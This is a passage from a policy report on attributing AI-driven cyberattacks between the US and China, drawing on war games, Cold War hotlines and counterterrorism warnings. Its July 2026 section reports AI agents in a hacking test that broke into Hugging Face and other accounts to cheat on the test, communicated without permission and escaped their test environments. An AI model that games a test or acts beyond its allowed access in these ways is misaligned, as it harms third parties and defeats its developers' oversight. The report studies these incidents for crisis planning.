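So the players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These are good ideas, and several are ways of containing a rogue AI. But some might not be "no-regret" from Beijing's point of view. If the United States hardened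 its military communications during an unexplained attack, Chinese officers could reasonably wonder whether it was preparing for war.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. Every group now said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Players wished the United States had already set up a back channel to Beijing for such a danger, so that both sides would be familiar with it. They also wanted a fast way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They doubted that the government could do this alone, because most AI experts work for companies and the evidence would be on networks the government does not own.

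The players wanted China's help against the AI, but they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis while the United States was distracted. They would have had to arrange both the help and the deterrence through the same few people.

In some earlier cyber war games, by contrast, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind the attack, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action," one player said. In Robot Insurgency, uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed players towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive. A government might therefore hesitate to accuse anyone while taking drastic steps that its rival could see and would have to interpret.

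RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise is a useful comparison because its players knew the threat came from a rival and could concentrate on how to respond. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes another exercise with a known attacker, which the Washington think tank held in July 2026 with members of two U.S. House committees. An AI agent played Beijing. Exercises like these may be good practice for a conflict with China, but they give officials no practice in questioning whether China is responsible.

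Robot Insurgency has serious limits as evidence about what great powers would do. The exercise had no Chinese players, so nobody could refuse the American request for help, suspect a trick or make a counter-offer. RAND's staff took notes on what the players discussed and wanted, but they didn't measure whether any response would have worked. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

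The biggest simplification was that the players were told the truth after a week, without having to investigate, and believed it. In a real crisis, the finding might come from a laboratory with a reputation to protect or from an intelligence agency that couldn't explain how it knew, and Beijing would have to believe it too. Smith and colleagues say future runs may let players attribute the attack quickly, which would show how much an early answer helps. Runs in which players get a wrong answer early would also be useful.

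Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects to catastrophe scenarios in general. He argues that for 30 years, people in American cybersecurity debates have imagined catastrophes and the press has then treated the scenarios as evidence of the threat. This is a good reason not to cite Robot Insurgency as a sign that such an attack is likely. It is a weaker objection to using the exercise to study how officials think, though they may think differently when people have actually died.

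*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis. One issue was whether to share intelligence about the threat with potential adversaries. Sharing it could help a rival that was also a victim, but it would show a guilty rival how much the investigators knew.

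### How much one clue should change

Suppose American officials are in the position of RAND's players in the first turn. They think there is a 60% chance that the rival is responsible, a 30% chance that criminals are, and a 10% chance that a rogue AI is. Then they learn that the attack is also damaging the rival's own networks. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Officials should ask how likely this damage would be under each explanation. A rival would rarely hurt itself, so they put the chance at 10% if the rival is guilty. They put it at 30% for criminals, who might hit targets in both countries, and at 90% for a rogue AI, which would spread almost anywhere. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each explanation's starting probability by the matching chance, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

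| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of damage to the rival | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 25% |
| Criminals | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 37.5% |
| Rogue AI | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 37.5% |

A single clue has cut the probability that the rival was responsible from 60% to 25%. But every explanation is now less than 50% likely, and a 25% chance that a nuclear power has just attacked is enough to keep armed forces on alert. The officials have good reason to talk to Beijing, but not to trust it.

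A guilty rival can do this calculation too, so it has a reason to fake damage at home to look innocent. It could report power cuts that never happened, or sacrifice a few provincial servers. Suppose American officials think that a guilty rival would stage damage 60% of the time. The rival's product in the table rises from 0.06 to 0.36, and the probability that it is guilty becomes about 67%, higher than before the news. If the chance of staged damage were 45%, the news would not change that probability at all.

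Real damage to a state doesn't prove that it didn't launch the attack either. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world and hit Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft.

An innocent rival would therefore need to signal its innocence with an act that a guilty one would lose too much by imitating. The loss has to fall mainly on the guilty. For example, the rival could shut down its largest AI data centres for a week and let foreign specialists confirm that they were off. A country with a rogue AI in its networks would need to clean those machines anyway, so it would lose relatively little. A country that had attacked to get ahead would give up much of what it hoped to gain, and might be switching off the system that was running its attack.

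If the chance of such a shutdown is 5% when the rival is responsible, 20% when criminals are and 60% when a rogue AI is, then the shutdown would lower the rival's probability from the figure in the table to 4% and raise the rogue AI's to 72%. Even officials who had put the rival at 67% because they suspected staged damage would lower their estimate to 20%. These figures assume that, for any given culprit, the shutdown is independent of the earlier damage. That assumption favors the rival, because a rival that faked one signal may try to fake another.

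The shutdown would leave open whether the AI came from the rival's laboratory, which is possible even if nobody is directing it. The rival could prove that it wanted the attack to stop while hiding that it had started the attack by accident.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, investigators had to identify a real attacker of this kind after a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and passwords. Hugging Face had informed the police and hired outside specialists. It knew that an AI had carried out the whole attack, but not which model it was or who was behind it.

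Hugging Face had plenty of technical evidence. Its AI tools went through more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. These models included Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face, an American company, then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines. The attacker turned out to be an American model.

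None of this revealed the source. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only that an AI agent system was responsible. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the breach during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (late August 2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and extended their access over the next two days. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on the company's own systems. On 20 July, staff connected this activity to the break-in, and on 21 July they told Hugging Face and the public.

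The source was therefore public ten days after the break-in. That is fast by the standards of Olympic Destroyer, and far faster than the almost three months Australia waited to hear about that June's breaches. But it became public because the owner of the models checked its own records and admitted what it found. Hugging Face's investigators had worked out what the attacker did but not who it was. If the models had belonged to a military laboratory, or to a company whose government had told it to keep quiet, the source might still be unknown.

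Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that for several days, OpenAI's employees didn't know what their models were doing. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating without permission and getting onto the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. If Beijing had asked Washington on 17 July whether an American company was behind the attack, American officials could have asked OpenAI and passed on a denial that was sincere but false.

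The motive would also have been hard to guess. OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test by looking for solutions online. Some continued for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed that the grading required more. An analyst in Beijing or Washington who saw a sophisticated attack on a company at the centre of the AI industry would have suspected espionage long before considering that AI agents were cheating on a test.

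OpenAI could establish this because it had the models' written reasoning, some of which described their actions as probably unauthorised. It released its account gradually. In late July, when Hugging Face published a 23-page report, OpenAI added only a short update and promised more, as Fortune (2026) reported. That update disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. The full technical report followed on 26 August, along with a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits OpenAI had brought in to study the models' behaviour.

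Anthropic also disclosed in July that internal models had hacked into third parties' systems, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. By 9 September, Techdirt counted three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

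The Hugging Face incident, like the Australian breaches, is only a borderline case of a rogue AI, but it should change the starting probabilities in the example above. Before July 2026, an official could reasonably have assumed that a person was behind any large attack. If that official now gave the rival 45%, criminals 25% and a rogue AI 30%, news of damage to the rival's networks would raise the rogue AI's probability to 69%, compared with 37.5% in the earlier example. Officials who have read about Hugging Face may also be quicker to consider a rogue AI when one is responsible.

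Beijing's public response was mostly about who should be scrutinized. Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers read as setting out Chinese conditions for talks on AI, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In it, CCTV attacked Anthropic and said the United States should investigate its own companies, and have outsiders audit them, before asking China to restrict AI models. It also called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition.

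The think tank infers that China's leaders believe their own laboratories are under control and that the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI is an American company rushing out a new model. If so, each government would begin an investigation suspecting the other country's laboratories. Damage in both countries would make a deliberate attack seem less plausible, but each government could still believe that the AI came from the other's laboratory.

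To tell a rogue AI from an American attack, Beijing would probably need evidence from inside an American company. The outside investigators in the Hugging Face case were American organisations working with OpenAI's agreement. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust such findings in an emergency, even if the AI incident channel could deliver them within minutes. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let the Chinese side ask questions. The two governments would then have examined at least one case together while neither was under attack.

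## Hotlines and accident notices between rivals

Before two governments can examine an incident together, one has to tell the other about it. Over much of the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders, agreed which accidents involving nuclear weapons and reactors to report, and opened offices to exchange routine notices. The United States and China also have hotlines, but Chinese officials have left several important calls unanswered.

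### The Moscow–Washington line

*In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed more than 12 hours to process one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how President Kennedy at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. Khrushchev broadcast one reply on Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow.

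The strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). Both governments liked the idea, but the talks stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States made a new proposal in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

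The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed in Geneva that June, set up the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government agreed to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither agreed to send messages or answer them. The American paper behind the proposal deliberately avoided listing the occasions for using the line. Its only example was a military crisis developing too fast for normal consultation.

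The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text instead of speech because the negotiators feared that leaders who spoke to each other would decide hastily, lose their tempers or suffer from bad translation. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side relied on its own translators to read the other's messages. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other's embassy, so a message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the other government.

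The two countries have replaced the equipment several times. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into use in 1978. They had added facsimile by 1986 and email by 2008.

### What leaders did with it

The line carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, as the Six-Day War began between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, urged President Johnson to restrain Israel. His message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Johnson replied within about an hour, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American ambassador to Moscow later said that the Soviets had asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine before they would begin. The two leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days.

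Some of these messages corrected dangerous mistakes. Soviet media were reporting that American aircraft had joined the attack on Egypt. Johnson denied it and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed his account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces heading there were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

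Soviet officials could check the first of these claims without trusting Johnson. Beijing would find it much harder to check an American assurance that no American laboratory was behind a cyberattack. Even in 1967, Kosygin never told Johnson that observations from Soviet ships had cleared the Americans, so American diplomats kept rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

But neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviets drafted their first message in advance to buy time for their allies, because it mentioned only the fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been in the war for hours. The evidence is circumstantial, and Moscow may simply have been badly informed.

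On 10 June, Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. The message went out at 8:48 a.m. Washington time and reached Johnson by 9:05, according to the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. Saunders noted in *Memorandum for the Record* that Richard Helms, who ran the CIA, said he had never heard such low voices in a meeting of that kind. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards Syria but sent calm replies, and the fighting ended that day.

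The line was also faster than the governments' other channels. Soviet diplomats at the United Nations waited so long for instructions that a deputy foreign minister rang New York on an open telephone line. On 10 June, a KGB officer arranged to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had settled the matter by the time they met. In an AI emergency, the difference in speed could be greater, since presidents could exchange messages in minutes while engineers might need days to work out what a model had done.

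By the next Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, the two powers were using ordinary diplomatic channels more than the hotline. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them over the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that leaders kept using it because it had become a symbol, a line on which each was supposed to act as if he trusted the other, even when he didn't. Brezhnev used it after Israel broke a ceasefire that he had negotiated with the Americans. He used it again after the United States raised its military alert level to DEFCON 3 in response to his warning that Soviet troops might intervene alone. That second message contained no further threats, and Nixon replied twice within hours.

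This is plausible but hard to prove. The argument rests on two crises that both ended well, and Simon and Simon acknowledge that deterrence and pressure on allies also helped to end them. Leaders have also used the hotline to send unfriendly messages. Miller cites Henry Kissinger, who recalled sending one during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan to keep up the pressure on Moscow. President Carter claimed that he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

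### Promises to report accidents

The hotline let each leader decide when to write. In September 1971, the two governments committed to reporting certain events, listed in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). Each must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also immediately try to make it harmless or destroy it. The two countries must also notify each other immediately if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create such a risk. Each country must also announce in advance any missile launch that will extend beyond its territory towards the other.

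The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of the agreement for thinking about AI. It means a government has to send notice before it knows what went wrong, which would rule out waiting for a finished investigation. But the agreement also assumes that everyone knows whose weapon it is, and the government that had the accident normally decides whether it could have led to war.

On 9 November 1979, a training program made American warning computers falsely show a large Soviet missile attack. Washington did not notify Moscow, and Brezhnev sent Carter a letter of complaint after reading about it in the press. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles. No public record shows that Moscow told Washington. Each government could say that the danger had passed within minutes, and neither much wanted to reveal that its warning system had failed.

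Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed centres where the United States and the Soviet Union would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, discuss their nuclear doctrines and stay in touch if terrorists got hold of a bomb. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two countries agreed in September 1987 to set up do much less. They exchange the notices that treaties require and have no role in managing crises, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987).

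The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have handled routine notices very well. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that American staff keep the line open day and night and test it every two hours. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent Russia 1,182 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both countries said they would still announce ballistic missile launches. The notices follow agreed formats, so no senior official has to decide each time whether to make contact.

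The centres can also carry unscheduled messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States went to DEFCON 3, the alert level that had alarmed Brezhnev in 1973. The Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush and offer help.

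Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. The scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Zhukov and Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war. Moscow might well have believed the American message of 2001 however it arrived, since people around the world had watched the towers fall.

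### Chernobyl

None of these arrangements covered civilian reactors. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet authorities began moving people out of the nearest town the following afternoon but told neither neighbouring countries nor the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak at the plant, but other stations found the same contamination, and the wind and the mix of radioactive particles pointed to the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the public about the accident until 14 May.

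Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks that summer, and governments adopted it on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it that day. Moscow had just learned that its neighbours could detect a large accident anyway, so it gave up little by promising to report the next one.

Under the convention, a state must notify others when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details such as the presumed cause and the weather. The duty covers private companies' facilities as well as the state's own. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five main nuclear powers said they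 would report those voluntarily.

| Arrangement | When a government must notify | Who can tell that the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Never; leaders use it as they see fit | Nobody |
| 1971 accidents agreement | Unexplained incidents and warning-system alarms that could lead to nuclear war; some planned missile launches | For incidents and alarms, mostly the government that has had one |
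| 1986 convention | Radioactive releases that may cross a border and matter for safety there | The state of origin at first, then its neighbours |
| 1988 launch agreement | Every launch of a long-range land- or submarine-based ballistic missile, a day in advance | Any country with satellites that detect launches |

The last of these, the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), extended the earlier rules on missile launches. It outlasted many other arrangements between Washington and Moscow, probably mainly because giving notice requires no judgement about danger and no admission of failure, and the other side will see the launch anyway.

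The 1986 convention had a more awkward test in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied any accident there, and no country has admitted to the release. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so it is unclear whether any country broke the convention.

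A duty to report AI incidents would have the same problem if its trigger were a phrase like "loss of control", which experts define in several ways. A government could wait until it was certain that the system had escaped, and by then the warning would be little use. A trigger closer to the launch agreement's might be a model running on machines where its developer did not put it. But outsiders would be less able to detect a failure to report than with a nuclear accident. Radioactive particles reveal much about the reactor they came from, and weather records show which way the wind was blowing. Hugging Face, by contrast, had a record of thousands of the intruder's actions and still could not name the laboratory it came from.

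### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed in April 1998 to set up a hotline between their presidents. A year later, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said the bombing was a mistake caused by outdated maps. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week.

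On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats and officers spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the American ambassador delivered a letter saying the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

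In 2008, the two defence ministries set up their own telephone link, and a line for cyber incidents followed in 2016. But Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times.

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises around the island. It also cancelled talks between senior Chinese and US commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation with the US on crime, drugs, migration and climate change. China cut these military contacts just when the two countries' forces were most likely to run into each other.

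The following February, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, but only after the Pentagon had announced that it was there. American officials called it a spy balloon, and on 4 February a US fighter shot it down. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for talks by using force.

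The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 resembles a rogue AI incident on a small scale. China said belatedly that it had lost control of an unmanned craft, and the United States did not believe it. Part of the Chinese account may have been true. American officials later said that winds might have pushed the balloon off its planned route, and the Pentagon concluded that it had not collected intelligence while over the country. By then, the secretary of state had postponed a visit to Beijing. The two militaries went most of the year without high-level contact, which resumed after President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California that November.

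Chinese officers have sometimes taken American calls. In October 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. China had something to gain from listening to both calls.

### Why China might not pick up

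Some Chinese officials and scholars argue that a crisis line encourages the behaviour that causes crises. If American commanders know that a quick call can smooth over a collision, they may send their aircraft closer to the Chinese coast. American officials often hear the line compared to a seat belt for a speeding driver. On this view, China is safer if the Americans worry about what would follow an accident.

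The argument makes sense for a country whose rival patrols near its shores but which seldom patrols near the rival's, but the evidence for it is weak. American aircraft flew these missions long before the 2008 link existed and kept flying them while most military contact was suspended in 2022 and 2023. If the lines made the Americans bolder, the suspension should have made them more careful, and it didn't visibly do so.

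China has also used military talks as leverage, breaking them off after American arms sales to Taiwan and after Pelosi's visit. American officials want lines to stay open because relations are bad, while Chinese officials tend to treat contact as a reward for good relations. Personal slights also hinder contact. In June 2023, China's new defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet Austin in Singapore, and Beijing pointed out that Li was under American sanctions.

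Another explanation is that the person near the telephone may have no authority to answer it. The Chinese military answers to the Communist Party's leaders, and an officer who speaks to the Americans before those leaders have agreed on a position takes a serious personal risk. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government that isn't used to routine communication without constant supervision. They quote a Chinese paper from August 2023 that put preventing crises ahead of controlling them and accused unnamed countries of creating crises and then offering to manage them.

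These explanations lead to different predictions about a rogue AI. If China mainly withholds contact as a punishment, it might answer at once when its own networks were failing, because silence would hurt it too. If officials stay silent because they lack instructions, a new kind of threat would make the silence longer. The delays of 1999 and 2001 fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. They also came when the Chinese public was furious and leaders had to agree on what to demand. Both conditions could easily recur if an American model had damaged Chinese hospitals.

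### A message about the servers in Ningbo

If American officials learned that the agents on the shipping firm's servers in Ningbo came from an American company, a working hotline would let them tell Beijing within minutes. Because the message would be coded, Chinese officials would have good reason to think it really came from the White House. The message could also explain an American step that might otherwise look like preparation for war, as the message of September 2001 did.

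Chinese officials would still have to decide whether the message was true, since a government that had launched the attack would send much the same one. Khrushchev falsely assured Kennedy through private channels that he would not put missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy then had little reason to believe anything else sent through them. The Americans would do best to include something Beijing could check, as Kosygin used his ships to check Johnson's claim. A list of infected machines in Ningbo would work, because Chinese engineers could inspect them that morning.

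Even if the engineers found exactly what the message described, Chinese leaders could still refuse to shut the servers down, or could demand to see the model's inner workings first. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 would not change this. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it has no means of verification or enforcement. The two governments could, however, use the channel for small matters before an emergency. If the first message Beijing received on it were about an emergency, somebody there would have to decide who was allowed to read it. In September 2001, Russian duty officers received the American message from an office that had been sending them notices for 13 years.

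## Warnings between rivals about terrorism after 2001

Within two weeks of the message of September 2001, the United States and Russia were acting almost like allies, and China was cautiously joining them. All three governments called terrorism a common enemy. Over the next 25 years, American and Russian agencies sometimes warned each other of attacks, and the Americans also warned Iran. These warnings are the closest existing practice to telling a rival that a rogue AI is in its networks. Like a rogue AI, groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State answer to no great power and have threatened several at once.

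### A common enemy

On 14 September 2001, Russia's defence minister ruled out NATO operations from the former Soviet republics of Central Asia. Ten days later, President Putin overruled him on television. Putin promised to share intelligence, opened Russian airspace to humanitarian flights and accepted that Central Asian governments might lend the Americans their airfields. By the end of the year, American forces had bases in Uzbekistan and in Kyrgyzstan, which borders China.

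Putin gave up some influence in the region but gained a good deal in return. Russia had been arming the Taliban's Afghan opponents for years, and now the United States was going to fight the Taliban directly. In the same speech, Putin gave separatist fighters in Chechnya, in southern Russia, 72 hours to start disarming. Two days later, the White House called on Chechen leaders to cut their ties with terrorists, a position much closer to Russia's view of that war than American officials had taken before.

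On 28 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373. It obliges every country to freeze terrorists' money, deny them refuge and exchange information to give other states early warning of attacks. The resolution does not define terrorism, and the vote might well have failed if it had. Governments spent the next two decades arguing over the definition.

China voted for the resolution, and in 2002 it let the FBI open an office at the American embassy in Beijing. The FBI already had one in Moscow. These offices mostly pass on letters and requests about individual suspects.

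### Russia's notice about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

In March 2011, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, wrote to the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living near Boston. The FSB said he had become a radical Islamist and was preparing to join militants in Russia. The letter was about a danger to Russia, and the FSB wanted to know if he travelled there.

An FBI agent interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the case in June. According to a review by DOJ OIG (2014), the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, and its counterparts at other agencies, the FBI wrote to the FSB in August and October to ask for anything else it had. The first letter wrongly described Tsarnaev as a former prosecutor in Kyrgyzstan. The reviewers found no sign that the FSB answered either letter before the attack. In September, the FSB had sent the CIA substantially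 the same information it had given the FBI. This put Tsarnaev on the American terrorist watchlist, but with a different spelling of his surname and different dates of birth from those in the FBI's record.

In January 2012, Tsarnaev flew to Moscow, as the FSB had predicted. A customs officer probably told the FBI agent, although neither man could remember it. The FBI's representative in Moscow never heard about the trip, which he later called "huge". He said the FBI would normally have reopened the case and asked the FSB what Tsarnaev was doing in Russia. The agent in Boston said he would have done nothing differently.

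On 15 April 2013, Tsarnaev and his brother set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. After the attack, Russia handed over details from wiretaps that it had previously held back. WBUR (2014) reported that it isn't clear the US government could have stopped Tsarnaev even if it had received these details earlier.

Russia had identified the attacker two years in advance, but it had named the wrong country and given little evidence. Some American officials blamed the FSB for withholding the wiretaps, while Russian officials could point out that they had sent the name twice. Both complaints are fair. With little more than a name to go on, the FBI made a routine check, and Russia didn't answer its request for more information.

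### Two tips about St Petersburg

The American warnings of 2017 and 2019 went much better, according to Meduza's *From St. Petersburg to Crocus City Hall* (2026). In December 2017, the FSB detained seven people it alleged were Islamic State members planning to bomb Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. Two days later, the Kremlin announced that information from the CIA had helped prevent the attack, and that Putin had phoned President Trump to thank him. In December 2019, Putin thanked Trump for another tip. The FSB then announced that it had detained two Russians planning an attack in the city over the New Year holidays, one of whom was later sentenced to eight years in a penal colony.

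Relations between the United States and Russia were bad in both years. The United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and the CIA had concluded that Putin ordered interference in the 2016 American election. The FSB acted on the information anyway. It was about specific plotters in one city, so the FSB could check it and make arrests without trusting the CIA about anything else.

The evidence that these tips stopped attacks comes mainly from the Russian government, which also wanted better relations with Trump. Still, crediting the CIA doesn't flatter Russia's security services, so the Kremlin probably had some reason to do it. Outsiders cannot tell how typical these cases are, because the public mostly hears of a warning when a leader gives thanks for it or people die despite it.

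### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies warn rivals partly because they have a "duty to warn", which requires them to alert the intended victims of a planned attack or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The practice is decades old, but James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, formally established it in a July 2015 directive, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). The duty applies when an agency has "credible and specific information" about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The victims may be foreigners and the target may be a building, so the duty would cover a plot against a Russian theatre.

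The exceptions are broad. An agency need not warn anyone if doing so would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. It also need not warn people who already know of the threat, or whom it reasonably believes to be terrorists. It may deliver a warning anonymously to protect a source. FAS, an American science policy organisation, found no statute or court ruling that specifically required agencies to give these warnings. Congress has since built on the directive in *Title 50, §3374* of the U.S. Code, but that section protects Americans inside the United States whom Iran and other adversaries are plotting to kill. A foreign government has no one to complain to if an agency fails to warn it.

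Sending a warning takes one message or meeting. The sender gives up no territory, weapons or technology, and it may protect its own citizens, such as Americans living in Moscow. The main risk is what the recipient can infer from the message. Suppose an American agency is reading an Islamic State cell's messages and tells the FSB which concert hall the cell has chosen. Only a few people know of the choice, so Russian officers can start to guess how the Americans found out. If they arrest one plotter clumsily or say too much in public, the others will change their phones, and the Americans may miss the next plot, which could be against New York.

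Officials and experts told The Washington Post that it is unusual to tell an adversary the specific target of a planned attack, because such details can expose the source. An agency can protect its source by leaving out the venue, but that makes the warning less useful. In May 2017, Trump told visiting Russian officials about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops. The information reportedly came from Israel, which had not agreed to share it, and American officials worried that Moscow could identify the source.

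### Kerman and Crocus City Hall

On 3 January 2024, bombers killed 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman. The United States had warned Iran of the threat a week earlier, with intelligence that CBS News described as actionable. The victims were commemorating Qassim Suleimani, a general whom American forces had killed four years before. Militias backed by Iran were attacking American personnel in the Middle East at the time of the warning, according to ABC 17 News' *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*. The two countries have no diplomatic relations, and the American official quoted in the Associated Press's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) did not say how the message reached Tehran.

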